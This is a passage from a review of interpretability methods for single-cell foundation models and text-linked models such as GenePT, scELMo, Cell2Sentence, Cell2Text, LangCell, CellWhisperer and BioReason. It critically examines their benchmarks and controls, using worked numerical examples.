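In practice, researchers know only a few of the true links. To imitate this, the team took the six other genes that changed most for each perturbed gene and revealed only which of the six were direct targets. They then counted how many of these targets appeared among a score's top 20 genes. All the scores clearly beat randomly chosen targets and a control that swapped the perturbations with one another. But none did significantly better on the true network than on rewired networks in which every gene kept its number of incoming and outgoing links.

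A hypothetical example shows how a score can pass the easier controls and fail this one. Suppose that of the six most-changed genes, A, B and C are direct targets and D, E and F are not. A score that ranks all six in its top 20 has a recall of 100%. Three targets drawn at random from all 127 other genes would give a recall of about 16%, so the score seems to reflect the network. But if the links are rewired so that B and E are the targets, its recall is still 100%. The score identifies the genes that changed, but it doesn't distinguish direct targets from indirect ones.

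Beating the rewired networks would have shown that a score does not succeed only by favouring strongly changed genes or genes with many links. Kendiukhov used a rewired version of TRRUST for the same purpose when testing attention in real cells. The failure may partly reflect a lack of data, since six genes per perturbation give 768 pairs to test, compared with 16,256 for the full network. But studies of real cells also lack data, because published lists of links are incomplete.

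The failure also limits what the scores can show during training. After five passes through the data, perturbation relevance found more of the known targets than it did in untrained models, but the predicted expression changes showed no such improvement. The team interprets this as a sign that perturbation-specific information emerges inside the model before it reaches the output. That could help developers monitor training, but it doesn't show that the model is learning which links are direct.

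### When the model has not learned the network

Researchers have used LRP to build gene networks before. *Interpretable deep learning in single-cell omics* describes scGeneRAI, which trains a network to predict one gene's expression from the expression of others and uses LRP to identify which genes contributed to each prediction. A link between a contributing gene and the predicted gene can be faithful to the model and still reflect only a shared regulator, as in the first example of S and T.

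Better attribution can help when a model has learned the relevant causes. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) trained a neural network to predict how far simulated cells had progressed through a process driven by a known set of transcription factors. Its causal variants of integrated gradients recovered these factors better than the ordinary version or DeepSHAP, another attribution method. This task is easier than recovering a gene regulatory network, which also requires linking each factor to its targets.

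In *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, Alwani and Wang tested whether the predictions themselves contain a causal network, without using explanations. Their benchmark, PerturbCausal, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It feeds the predicted responses of four models into four causal-discovery algorithms, which infer directed links from patterns in data, and compares the links they infer with real Perturb-seq screens. With predictions from GEARS, CPA and Geneformer, the algorithms did not significantly outperform a sparse linear regression trained only on control cells. With predictions from STATE they did, but the F1 was only 0.462, and they missed more than half of the real links.

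One reason is that the models predict similar, widespread changes for different perturbations and overestimate their size. Alwani and Wang corrected the sizes by quantile matching, which replaces each predicted value with the real value of the same rank. This fixed the sizes exactly but closed only about 40% of the gap in recovering causal links. The rest of the gap comes from errors in how the genes vary together. The model can predict a realistic range of values for both S and T but still get the relationship between them wrong, and causal-discovery algorithms depend on that relationship.

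An explanation cannot reveal a causal network that the model has not learned. If a model predicts nearly the same response to silencing two different regulators, a faithful explanation will attribute both responses to much the same features. Researchers therefore need evidence that the model's predictions distinguish one perturbation from another before they infer a network from relevance scores.

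*When Does Gene Regulatory Network Inference Break?* (2026) points out that a model can accurately predict the average effect of a perturbation without identifying the direct regulators. In the chain from R through S to T, a model could learn that perturbing R raises T by 0.25 and leave out S. A faithful explanation of that model would link R directly to T, even though R acts through S.

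## Gene embeddings made from written descriptions: GenePT and its successors

Geneformer and scGPT learn about a gene only from the cells in which it appears. Biologists have written summaries of what most human genes do, often after changing the gene and recording what happened. In *Simple and effective embedding model for single-cell biology built from ChatGPT*, Chen and Zou (2024) introduced GenePT, which turns these summaries into gene embeddings without pretraining a model on any cells.

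### From a gene summary to a cell embedding

GenePT starts from the short summary that the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) publishes for each gene. An OpenAI text encoder, a type of language model, converts the summary into a vector, or list of numbers. Genes whose summaries have similar meanings tend to get similar vectors.

To represent a cell, the version called GenePT-w averages the vectors of its genes, weighted by their expression. If gene $g$ has expression $x_g$ and vector $e_g$, the cell's embedding is

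$$c=\frac{\sum_g x_g\,e_g}{\sum_g x_g}.$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that the T cell gene CD3E has the vector (1, 0), the B cell gene MS4A1 has (0, 1) and the housekeeping gene ACTB has (0.6, 0.8). A T cell with expression values of 6, 0 and 4 for these genes has the embedding $0.6\times(1,\,0)+0.4\times(0.6,\,0.8)=(0.84,\,0.32)$. A B cell with values of 0, 6 and 4 has the embedding (0.24, 0.92). The cosine similarity between the two cells is 0.58, although ACTB is the only gene active in both. To label a new cell, Chen and Zou find the ten labelled cells with the most similar embeddings and take the most common label among them.

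A second version, GenePT-s, lists the cell's gene names from most to least active and passes the list to the encoder as one text. It uses no descriptions, so any biological knowledge must come from what the encoder learned about gene names in training.

GenePT-w gives a gene such as CD3E the same vector in every cell, regardless of the other genes' expression, so its gene vectors cannot show that a gene has different roles in a T cell and a neuron. A transformer such as scGPT can adjust a gene's embedding to the expression of other genes in the cell.

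### scELMo, scGenePT and the ontology claim

*Embeddings from language models are good learners for single-cell data analysis* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes scELMo, which uses gene descriptions written by GPT-3.5. This covers more genes than GenePT did, but the descriptions can be wrong. When one expert checked descriptions of 20 genes and 20 proteins against curated databases, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the most accurate of the models tested.

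Liu and colleagues also compare two ways of averaging. One divides the weighted sum by the cell's total expression, as in the formula above, and the other by the number of genes. They say the first accounts for expression levels, but in their formulas both do. In the example, the second method gives the T cell (2.8, 1.07), which is longer than (0.84, 0.32) but points in the same direction. The shared direction explains why the two methods label cells almost identically in their results, although the difference in length can affect clustering.

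scELMo can also add the embedding of a description of the cell's type. Clustering scores then come close to 1, which the team takes as a sign that the type embeddings are meaningful. However, the clusters are supposed to recover the cell types, and each cell's embedding now contains the answer.

scGenePT, from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, combines text with a model trained on cells. It adds a vector made from text to those that scGPT already sums for each gene. According to a news report on vbdata.cn, the text comes from NCBI, from the protein database UniProt and from Gene Ontology annotations. The tutorial *Try Models* offers separately trained versions for different sources, so users can compare, for example, Gene Ontology terms with NCBI and UniProt summaries.

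Dip and colleagues' survey credits GenePT, scELMo and a model called CellLM with "ontology-based interpretability". For GenePT this is true only in a loose sense. In the talk *Language-guided biology*, Zou (2025) showed a sample description of the gene CD24 that mentions two Gene Ontology annotations, protein kinase binding and carbohydrate binding. The encoder receives these as ordinary words, without the ontology's identifiers or the relations between its terms, and no part of the resulting vector identifies a term. scELMo uses the Gene Ontology mainly to test groups of genes after the embeddings are made. Of these models, only scGenePT takes ontology annotations as a separate input.

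CellLM seems to be in the wrong category. Zhao and colleagues trained it in 2023 on the gene expression of about two million healthy and cancerous cells, and "language model" in its name refers to the method, not to written text.

### Replacing the text with random numbers

If text vectors help label cells because they contain biological knowledge, meaningless vectors should do much worse. Liu and colleagues tested this by training a small neural network on expression data together with gene vectors from different sources, including meaningless ones. The table gives F1 averaged over cell types, so rare types count as much as common ones.

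| Source of the gene vectors | Pancreas | Aorta | Blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 descriptions | 0.687 | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| NCBI summaries, as in GenePT | 0.680 | 0.946 | 0.801 |
| Random numbers | 0.680 | 0.882 | 0.835 |
| Fine-tuned scGPT, for comparison | 0.741 | 0.937 | 0.807 |

In the pancreas, the text added almost nothing. In blood, random vectors beat the NCBI summaries, though GPT-3.5's descriptions did better than both. Both kinds of text clearly beat random vectors only in the aorta.

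Random vectors work because an expression-weighted average of them still records which genes are active. If every gene has its own long random vector, two cells with different active genes will have different averages, and the network can learn which averages belong to which cell type. Accurate cell-type labels are therefore weak evidence that a model has used the content of the gene descriptions.

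Without this extra training, performance depends more on the text vectors, and the results were mixed. In the pancreas, GenePT-w had an F1 of 0.650, far above the 0.357 of principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of compressing expression data without any text. In the aorta, GenePT-w scored 0.720 and PCA scored 0.910. In blood, where the cells came from several laboratories, both were poor, with GenePT-w at 0.315 and PCA at 0.285, while scGPT reached 0.789.

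### Hiding the gene names

A related control disguises the names in a GenePT-s-style list. Palayew, Wang and Bader ran it in *Towards Applying Large Language Models to Complement Single-Cell Foundation Models*, the study that also shuffled gene order. They replaced each gene name with a meaningless ten-character code, the same one in every cell, and gave the lists to the text encoder Ember-V1. In a second version, every occurrence of a gene got a new code. These are the results for the aorta:

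| Input to the encoder | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real gene names, in order | 0.906 | 0.841 |
| One fixed code per gene | 0.830 | 0.605 |
| One fixed code per gene, shuffled | 0.615 | 0.216 |
| A new code at every occurrence | 0.311 | 0.077 |

Replacing gene names with fixed codes hides which genes make insulin or mark a T cell, yet the encoder's accuracy falls only to 0.830. The encoder can still match strings, because two cells of the same type share many codes in similar positions. Using new codes at every occurrence removes this overlap, and performance collapses. Much of the encoder's success on this task therefore comes from comparing lists, which requires no knowledge of biology. The encoder behind the original GenePT lost even less accuracy than Ember-V1 when fixed codes replaced the names.

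F1 fell much more than accuracy, which suggests that performance dropped most on rare cell types. Knowledge of gene names may help where there are few labelled cells to compare with. But a random ten-character code probably also takes up more of the encoder's limited input than a typical gene name, so fewer genes would fit. Swapping the real names among the genes, in the same way for every cell, would avoid most of this problem.

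The team's other evidence for biological knowledge is less convincing. With a small classifier on top of Ember-V1, integrated gradients and LIME both ranked known markers among the top ten genes for each pancreas cell type. But any accurate classifier trained on labelled cells would probably rely on those markers, even if codes replaced the gene names. When the team embedded the marker names by themselves, markers of the same pancreas cell type had an average similarity of 0.644, compared with 0.623 for markers of different types. The difference is small, though it can't come from the expression data.

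Palayew and colleagues then combined Ember-V1 and scGPT in scMPT, which trains a small network on both embeddings. On the pancreas data, scMPT had an F1 of 0.745, compared with 0.684 for Ember-V1 and 0.592 for scGPT with similar networks, although Ember-V1 alone had slightly higher accuracy than scMPT. The two embeddings evidently contain different information. Given the results of the name-hiding test, what the text encoder contributes may not all be knowledge from the literature.

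The descriptions do matter when the task is about genes rather than cells. *Guidance for high-quality functional gene embeddings from large language models* found that embeddings of bare gene identifiers were only weakly organised by function, while embeddings of functional descriptions did consistently better. The encoder matters too. *GenePT Revisited* replaced only the encoder in the GenePT pipeline, and newer encoders improved results by 1% to 17%.

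### Shared functions and unseen perturbations

GenePT's most striking result on genes comes from a test of whether two genes share a function. Zou reports that a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) reached an AUROC of 0.82 with GenePT vectors, compared with 0.66 for Geneformer's and an earlier best of 0.77. Zou notes that the descriptions don't contain the gene pairs being predicted, but the classifier can still infer a shared function if, for example, both summaries mention carbohydrate binding. The test shows that the vectors preserve the content of the summaries, which is useful, but it mainly tests recall of published knowledge.

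Predicting the results of new experiments is harder. The usual task is to train a model on the measured effects of perturbing some genes and predict the effects of perturbing others. A text vector can help if genes with similar descriptions have similar effects, as genes for two parts of the same protein complex might. Zou reports that predictions from simple models using GenePT vectors correlated better with the measurements than scGPT's did on six datasets. In K562 cells, for example, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.44.

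Csendes, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking foundation cell models for post-perturbation RNA-seq prediction*, added the baselines needed to interpret such numbers. They gave random forests different descriptions of the perturbed gene and correlated the predicted changes in expression with the measured ones. The simplest baseline always predicts the average of the training perturbations.

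| Method | Adamson | Norman | Replogle K562 | Replogle RPE1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training average | 0.711 | 0.557 | 0.373 | 0.628 |
| Fine-tuned scGPT | 0.641 | 0.554 | 0.327 | 0.596 |
| Random forest, scGPT gene embeddings | 0.727 | 0.583 | 0.421 | 0.635 |
| Random forest, Gene Ontology terms | 0.739 | 0.586 | 0.480 | 0.648 |
| Random forest, scELMo text vectors | 0.706 | 0.663 | 0.471 | 0.651 |

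On the Norman and K562 data, where perturbations differ most, text vectors beat the average by about 0.1. This is the best evidence that written descriptions add information about cells, since the model wasn't trained on the effects of the test perturbations. On the Adamson data, where most perturbations have similar effects, the text didn't help.

Gene Ontology terms did about as well as the text vectors on three of the four datasets, without any language model. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about what the gene does, whether it is given as text or as ontology terms. A random forest on ontology terms is also easier to inspect, because each input has a name. The team also found that scELMo vectors were more similar than scGPT's for genes in the same pathway, but less similar for genes linked in a database of regulatory relationships. Text seems to group genes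 by biological process more than by regulatory relationship.

scGenePT's developers reached a more favourable view of learned embeddings in their October 2024 preprint. They found text vectors weaker than scGPT's own when used alone, but helpful when added to them. Liu and colleagues likewise improved GEARS, a perturbation model that uses a graph of related genes, by adding scELMo vectors to its gene embeddings.

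Liu and colleagues also looked for treatments by simulating gene deletions in diseased heart cells with scELMo, as Theodoris and colleagues did with Geneformer. They tested the ten genes whose expression differed most between diseased and healthy cells. Deleting one of these genes removes a difference between the two groups, so it tends to bring their average embeddings closer together whether or not the gene causes the disease. The selected genes included GSN, which the Geneformer experiments had supported, but also NPPB, which heart muscle switches on in response to strain. Another was TTTY10, a gene on the Y chromosome, which could have been selected only because the patient groups contained different proportions of men.

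### Well-studied and little-studied genes

A gene's description can only contain what researchers have found out, and some genes are studied far more than others. Brechtmann, Bechtler and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of input data modality choices on functional gene embeddings*, cite an estimate that 95% of life science publications concern about 5,000 human proteins. They measured how this imbalance affects gene embeddings, though not ones made by a language model. One set came from STRING, a network of protein links based partly on text mining and curated databases. Another came only from genome-wide measurements and protein sequences, which don't depend on how much a gene has been studied.

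The STRING embeddings were better at predicting curated lists of disease genes, but almost every gene on those lists had at least 15 publications. The team then predicted the results of genome-wide association studies, which search the DNA of many people for variants linked to a trait. STRING lost its advantage on this task because its predictions were worse for genes with fewer publications, and they fell behind the genome-wide embeddings for genes with fewer than 50. The team also found that STRING's input included earlier findings about a trait used in the tests. STRING linked the genes TBL2 and GALNT2 partly because a 2008 study had connected both with triglycerides, a type of blood fat, and one test was to predict the results of a newer triglyceride study.

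GenePT and scELMo probably both lack informative text for genes that have been little studied. *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses* (2026) retrieved NCBI summaries for 18,753 human protein-coding genes, which is nearly all of them, but a gene can have a summary even when little is known about it. Asking a language model to write the text doesn't solve this. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026) found that language models describe gene function less reliably for genes that receive little research attention, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3.5 can't provide meaningful information about recently discovered genes.

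When two obscure genes have nearly the same summary, saying only that their function is unknown, their vectors will also be nearly the same. If one gene is active only in a rare cell type and the other only in neighbouring cell types, GenePT-w will barely capture the difference, whereas random vectors would distinguish the two genes. Splitting the results by number of publications, as Brechtmann and colleagues did, would show how much this matters.

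### What a reader can trace back to the text

Each gene vector in GenePT comes from a readable text summary, and Chen and Zou have released both the summaries and the vectors. Gene embeddings in scGPT have no such text behind them. If two genes are close neighbours in GenePT, a biologist can compare their summaries to look for a reason. That reason is still a guess, because the encoder may have responded to a shared disease, a stock phrase or the length of the text. A direct test would be to delete the suspected phrase from both summaries, embed them again and check whether the genes are still neighbours.

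A summary may also include a causal fact that expression data can't supply, such as that one gene's protein switches on another gene. But similarity between embeddings is symmetric, so two genes being neighbours doesn't show which one acts on the other. To learn that, the reader has to go back to the summary and the experiments behind it.

Tracing a prediction about a cell is harder. Suppose a linear classifier scores the T cell from the first example by multiplying the two numbers in its embedding by 2 and −1 and adding the results, which gives 1.36. Because the embedding is a weighted sum, the score divides exactly into 1.2 from CD3E and 0.16 from ACTB. This shows that CD3E mattered most, but not which statement in its summary was responsible, or whether any was, since a random vector could have produced the same score. With a random forest or a neural network, even dividing the score among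 genes requires an attribution method. Researchers could test whether the meaning of the text matters by giving each gene another gene's summary, retraining the classifier and comparing the results. If the classifier does just as well, the summaries don't explain its predictions.

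## Models that describe cells in words: Cell2Sentence, Cell2Text and CellWhisperer

GenePT and scELMo take written descriptions as input but output vectors. Other models that link cells to text return words. Cell2Sentence and Cell2Text generate a label or description for a cell, LangCell picks the best-fitting description from a list, and CellWhisperer answers questions about cells in a chat window. Kharouiche, Markogiannakis and colleagues (2025) call such outputs "inherently interpretable" in *Cell2Text*. Biologists can read these outputs, but whether they explain anything depends partly on where the training text came from.

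### A cell as a list of gene names

*Cell2Sentence* (Levine, Rizvi and colleagues, 2024) represents a cell as a "cell sentence", a list of its gene names ranked from most to least active. An ordinary language model can process this list without any new parts. The list omits the exact expression levels, but a straight line fitted to the logarithm of each gene's rank recovers about 81% of the variation in expression in a set of immune cells. The list can therefore be converted back into approximate expression levels. A model can also generate a gene list for a requested cell type.

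Without Geneformer's scaling, housekeeping genes tend to fill the top of the list. Scarce transcription factors come late, and some are left out of the input to the GPT-2 versions, which received only 100 genes per cell.

The model learns by predicting the next word, which here means predicting each gene from the more active genes before it, as the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes. Engineers call this causal attention, but "causal" refers only to the order of the tokens. If a transcription factor ranks below its target, the model can't use the factor when it processes the target. In *Scaling Large Language Models for Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis*, Rizvi, Levine and colleagues (2025) discuss this limit for C2S-Scale, a family of larger Cell2Sentence models with up to 27 billion parameters. They write that the model captures predictive correlations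 and is not designed to infer causal relationships between genes.

The training text for Cell2Sentence came from dataset labels, the abstracts of the studies that produced the cells, and synthetic summaries of those abstracts. Some of this text describes the study better than the cell. In the collection of 37 million cells, a liver cell from a study of brain and liver has the tissue label "Brain, Liver". One sample output describes the study as using single-nucleus sequencing to map the cell types of the adult human brain, which nobody could learn from a single cell's gene list.

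Levine and colleagues tested abstract generation on 19 studies held out of training. They generated abstracts from 30 cells per study and compared their text embeddings with those of the real abstracts. The generated abstracts were significantly closer to the real abstract of the same study than to those of other studies (p = 0.003). GPT-3.5, given ten examples in its prompt, showed no significant difference. The generated text therefore depends on the cell to some extent, though getting the tissue right might be enough to pass this test.

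Cell2Sentence used names as target labels and scored them without an ontology. A label could combine a cell type, a treatment and its duration. On immune cells treated with signalling proteins, Cell2Sentence got the whole label right for 14.9% of cells, compared with 13.4% for Geneformer. With credit for each correct part, Cell2Sentence scored 63.9% and Geneformer 60.0%.

C2S-Scale's training data included text written by other language models. GPT-4o wrote captions for groups of annotated cells, and GPT-4.5 helped create 2,000 question-answer pairs from cell data and the matching papers. Rizvi and colleagues scored the captions with BERTScore, which pairs each word in a generated text with the most similar word in a reference text and averages the similarities. They then used the same kind of score as a reward in further training on the questions. This trains the model to produce answers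 that resemble the reference answers, including any facts that came from the paper rather than the cells.

### A drug prediction tested in the laboratory

In a later version of the preprint, Rizvi, Levine and colleagues (2025) used C2S-Scale for a simulated drug screen in two biological settings. The model predicted that silmitasertib, a drug that blocks a kinase enzyme, would increase antigen presentation when combined with interferon, an immune signalling protein. Antigen presentation is the display of protein fragments on a cell's surface, which helps the immune system recognise tumour cells.

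The team tested this in human cell models that were not in the training data. Google's *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* reports that silmitasertib alone had no effect, a low dose of interferon alone had a modest effect, and the combination raised antigen presentation by roughly 50%. This is a good test because the model had predicted that the drug's effect would depend on interferon, and the team tried each treatment alone as well as together.

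The experiment tested the model's prediction, not an explanation of it. The result does not show which input genes led to the model's prediction of silmitasertib, whether that prediction depended on something about the drug in the model's earlier text training, or how the drug acts inside the cell. As with Geneformer's heart genes, one confirmed candidate is not enough to estimate a success rate.

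### From Geneformer's embeddings to a paragraph

In Cell2Text, Geneformer produces an embedding for each of up to 4,096 genes in a cell. A small network called an adapter converts these embeddings into vectors like those a language model normally receives for words. The language model, a version of Llama or Gemma with 1 or 4 billion parameters, then generates a description of the cell. Training adjusts the adapter and the language model but leaves Geneformer unchanged.

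Kharouiche and colleagues automatically assembled training descriptions for a million cells. Each description combines the cell's recorded type, tissue, disease and donor details with the Cell Ontology's definition of that type. It ends with the definitions of the cell's two most active gene sets, out of 34. The model therefore learns to reproduce text that comes partly from the ontology.

Much of a description therefore follows from the label. Every ciliated cell of the windpipe gets the same statement about cilia moving mucus, whatever its own genes show, so a model that can identify the cell type can also produce that statement. The gene-set statements are based on the individual cell's expression, and Cell2Text was less successful with these. It named both sets correctly for 42% of cells, compared with 44% for decision trees trained on Geneformer's embeddings.

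The team extracted labels from the generated text and found that the Gemma version named the right cell type for 77.8% of cells, compared with 67.3% for a linear classifier on Geneformer. Kharouiche and colleagues take this as evidence that learning to write descriptions gives the model a richer representation of the cell. But the classifier received only one summary embedding per cell, while Cell2Text received thousands of gene embeddings and had billions of adjustable parameters. A fairer control would give the same gene embeddings to a classifier of similar size. Accuracy for disease was 77.3%, but always answering "normal" would score about 59%, the share of cells in the dataset labelled normal.

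The descriptions also had a BERTScore of about 0.94, which the team considers a sign that they are scientifically sound. But a 100-word description could still score high if its only error were "CD8" in place of "CD4", which names the wrong kind of T cell. The paper doesn't give the score for a description of a different cell, which would make 0.94 easier to interpret.

### Partial credit for a near miss

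Ordinary accuracy treats "T cell" and "neuron" as equally wrong answers for a CD4 T cell. Kharouiche and colleagues therefore also scored the answers with the Cell Ontology. Their method, personalised PageRank, imagines a walker who starts at the true cell type, moves at random along the links between broader and narrower types, and keeps jumping back to the start. The share of time that the walker spends at another type measures how closely the two are related. For the true type $c_i$ and the predicted type $c_j$, the score is

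$$S(c_i,c_j)\propto\log\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{PPR}(c_j\mid c_i)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{PPR}$ is that share and $\tau$ sets the scale. The team then rescales the scores so that a correct answer gets 1.

For example, suppose the walker starts at "CD4 T cell" and spends 40% of the time there, 10% at "T cell" and 0.01% at "neuron". With $\tau=0.01$, the three logarithms are 3.71, 2.40 and 0.01. Dividing by 3.71 gives scores of 1 for "CD4 T cell" (the right answer), 0.65 for "T cell" and 0.003 for "neuron". In the real ontology, the average score for a pair of types is 0.049.

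The Gemma version of Cell2Text had the highest average score, 0.856. Kharouiche and colleagues conclude that its errors tend to be close relatives of the right answer and that simpler classifiers lack this grasp of how cell types are related. But the average includes the correct answers, which all score 1. Subtracting them gives the average credit for a wrong answer, in the last column:

| Model | Correct cell type | Average ontology score | Average credit per wrong answer |
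|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on Geneformer | 67.3% | 0.806 | 0.41 |
| Decision trees on Geneformer | 50.7% | 0.637 | 0.26 |
| Cell2Text, Llama with limited fine-tuning | 70.9% | 0.756 | 0.16 |
| Cell2Text, Llama | 76.9% | 0.853 | 0.36 |
| Cell2Text, Gemma | 77.8% | 0.856 | 0.35 |

Cell2Text's wrong answers are much closer to the true cell types than randomly paired types are to each other, but the linear classifier's wrong answers are closer still. Cell2Text makes fewer errors, so the cells it gets wrong may be harder. Even so, these numbers do not support the claim that it makes better mistakes.

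The score also doesn't distinguish answers that are too vague from answers that are too specific. "T cell" is a true but vague description of a CD4 T cell, whereas "CD4 T cell" may be false for a cell known only to be a T cell. The method uses links without a direction, so it has no separate penalty for being too specific. The prompt in *SC-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for language models on single-cell tasks, calls for the most specific type that the genes support, or for a broader parent type and a note of the uncertainty if the evidence is ambiguous.

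A simpler approach is to merge related cell types before scoring. *Astrocyte and Microglial Transcriptional Programs in the Atypical Teratoid/Rhabdoid Tumor Microenvironment* does this for 516 cell nuclei from around a type of brain tumour. It sorts C2S-Scale's labels and the published ones into eight broad groups and compares the groups. This avoids counting small differences in naming as errors, but it would also hide a confusion between T cells and B cells, because both belong under "other immune".

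### Pulling matching cells and texts together

LangCell and CellWhisperer learn a shared space of embeddings in which a cell lies close to its own description. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LangCell*, use Geneformer to embed the cells and PubMedBERT, a model trained on biomedical text, to embed the descriptions. Training takes a batch of $T$ matched pairs and minimises a contrastive loss,

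$$L=-\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(\log\frac{e^{s(c_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(c_i,t_j)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s(c_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(c_j,t_i)/\tau}}\right),$$

where $s(c_i,t_j)$ is the cosine similarity between cell $i$ and text $j$, and $\tau$ now controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. The first fraction is the probability of picking the right text for a cell, and the second is the probability of picking the right cell for a text.

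Suppose a batch contains a T cell and a B cell with their descriptions, and $\tau$ is 0.1. The T cell has a similarity of 0.8 with its own description and 0.6 with the B cell's. The B cell has a similarity of 0.7 with its own description and 0.4 with the T cell's. The probability of picking the right description is $e^{8}/(e^{8}+e^{6})=0.88$ for the T cell and 0.95 for the B cell. The probability of picking the right cell is 0.98 given the T cell's description and 0.73 given the B cell's. The loss is the average of the four negative logarithms, $(0.127+0.049+0.018+0.313)/4=0.127$. If training lowers the similarity between the T cell and the B cell's description from 0.6 to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.023.

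The model can lower the loss by using any feature that separates the right pairs from the wrong ones. If one marker gene is enough to distinguish the cells in a batch, the model can reach a low loss without linking the other statements in a description to any gene.

LangCell's training set has 27.5 million cells from the public CELLxGENE collection. To create the training text, Zhao and colleagues took eight facts about each cell, such as its type, tissue and disease, and expanded them with descriptions from biomedical ontologies. To label a new cell, LangCell compares it with a description of each candidate type. On a set of blood cells, it was right 86.5% of the time without any labelled examples from that dataset, while Geneformer reached 88.0% with nine examples per type. Needing no new labelled examples is a practical advantage, but LangCell had already trained on millions of cells with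 written descriptions of their types. On a harder test with 161 cell types from many organs, including 66 types absent from its training set, Zhao and colleagues report that LangCell found the right descriptions more often than an earlier text-based method that had trained on up to 30% of the types.

CellWhisperer's text is more varied. In *Multimodal learning enables chat-based exploration of single-cell data*, Schaefer, Peneder and colleagues (2025) collected about 1.08 million expression profiles. Most came from bulk samples, which mix many cells, and the rest were averages over similar single cells. A language model condensed each profile's records, often including the study's abstract, into a short description. CellWhisperer was then trained with the same kind of loss to match profiles and descriptions. Ontology terms appear mainly in the evaluation, as cell type labels and gene set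 names.

Without further training, CellWhisperer distinguished 20 common cell types with an AUROC of 0.94, 177 cell types with 0.91 and 229 disease subtypes with 0.82, though it often failed to pick the exact type among the 177. Schaefer and colleagues also gave the model only the names of 8,812 gene sets, such as "colorectal cancer", and scored how well each name fitted each sample. These scores tended to be higher in samples where the genes in the set were more active, although the matching model had not trained on any gene sets. It had therefore learned some connections between words and genes, but it could have learned them from co-expression and disease labels alone.

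### A correct description is not a reason

A model could give the same description of a B cell whether it relied on the marker gene MS4A1, hundreds of small differences, or a technical trace from the laboratory that supplied most of the B cells in its training data. Adding "it expresses MS4A1" would not show which of these the model used, because a model trained on descriptions of B cells may mention the gene simply because it often appears alongside the name. Attribution scores for Cell2Sentence, for example, fell mostly on the first genes in the list, which readers could not tell from a generated label.

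CellWhisperer's chat model, a version of Mistral 7B, sometimes invents details such as "T cells from an 85-year-old male". Schaefer and colleagues attribute this to the many donor details in the training text. Even a correct list of active genes is weak evidence of why the model gave its answer, because the web tool includes the names of the top 50 genes in a hidden prompt and the model can copy them.

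Text has not replaced attention maps either. Levine and colleagues still visualised attention to show which genes received the most weight when Cell2Sentence predicted drugs and cell lines.

Defenders of text bridges can reply that a description is at least checkable. A biologist may not know what would make a bright square in a heat map wrong, but an ontology term has a definition and usually some known markers. When Schaefer and colleagues searched colon samples for stem cells, the chat suggested that the selected group included stem cells expressing the gene LGR5. They confirmed that LGR5 was active there and then found similar cells with a conventional analysis, which took about 400 lines of code. (They also call the two analyses consistent on inflammation, although their text reports higher stem cell scores in healthy tissue for one and in inflamed tissue for the other. This may be a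 slip.)

This helps anyone who wants to catch wrong labels, and it is the strongest argument for what Dip and colleagues call the improved interpretability of text bridges. But checking a description can't show whether the genes that make it true are the ones that led the model to it. Schaefer and colleagues themselves recommend CellWhisperer for exploration and write that conventional analysis is easier to trace.

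### Changing the cell and checking the text

To find out whether generated statements depend on the cell, researchers can keep the question and change the data. Schaefer and colleagues did this with 200 question-and-answer pairs that they had kept out of training. They measured how well CellWhisperer's chat model predicted each reference answer, using its perplexity,

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k\right),$$

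where $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to the $k$-th of the answer's $n$ tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if every token has a probability of 0.1, it is 10. They calculated it once with the matching expression profile and 30 times with profiles from other samples. The matching profile gave the better result about 90% of the time.

The answers therefore depend on the data, which is better evidence of faithfulness than a correct description alone. But the team swapped whole profiles, so the test does not identify the genes responsible. An answer may also contain one statement that depends on the individual cell and five that follow from its type, and a single perplexity for the whole answer can't separate them. The test also used reference answers, not the model-generated answers that users read.

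A more specific test would delete or swap marker genes. The attribution study described earlier altered genes in Cell2Sentence's input, but it tracked a probe's score, not the generated text. Researchers could remove MS4A1 and other B cell markers from a B cell's gene list and compare the new description with one generated after removing unrelated genes from similar ranks. They could also replace the markers with those of a T cell. If the label changes only when the markers change, the model depends on them. If the label stays the same, the remaining genes were enough to identify the cell. If the description still states that the cell expresses MS4A1 after that gene is removed, the model has inferred this from the other genes or from the name "B cell", and readers should not take it as a report of the data.

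## Models that write out their reasoning: BioReason and rBio

Some language models write out a series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A trace appears to give the reasons for the answer, which a description of a cell does not. BioReason generates traces that lead from a DNA variant to a disease, and rBio generates them for questions about silencing genes. Unlike agents, neither model calls tools or databases, so every step must come from its input or training.

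### From a DNA variant to a disease

*BIOREASON* (Fallahpour, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) connects a DNA model to a language model. The DNA model, either Evo 2 or the Nucleotide Transformer, processes a reference sequence and a variant of it. The sequences average about 4,000 letters, and most pairs differ by one to three letters. A learned weight matrix converts the DNA embeddings into vectors of the same length as the word embeddings in the language model, a version of Qwen3. The language model receives these vectors followed by a written question. Training leaves the DNA model unchanged.

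The question already gives BioReason a lot of information by describing the gene and its pathway, with symbols for which molecules activate or inhibit each other. The pathways come from KEGG, a curated database that also links them to diseases. The dataset has 1,449 variants and 37 diseases, and its training traces average about 300 words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote these traces with the help of KEGG's disease information, so BioReason learned from explanations of known answers rather than from records of someone working out an answer.

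The first version of the paper reports these results for 290 test variants, with F1 averaged over diseases:

| Model | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleotide Transformer alone | 86.6% | 69.8% |
| Evo 2 alone | 88.3% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, with the DNA as ordinary text | 93.5% | 85.4% |
| Nucleotide Transformer and Qwen3-4B | 96.9% | 89.0% |
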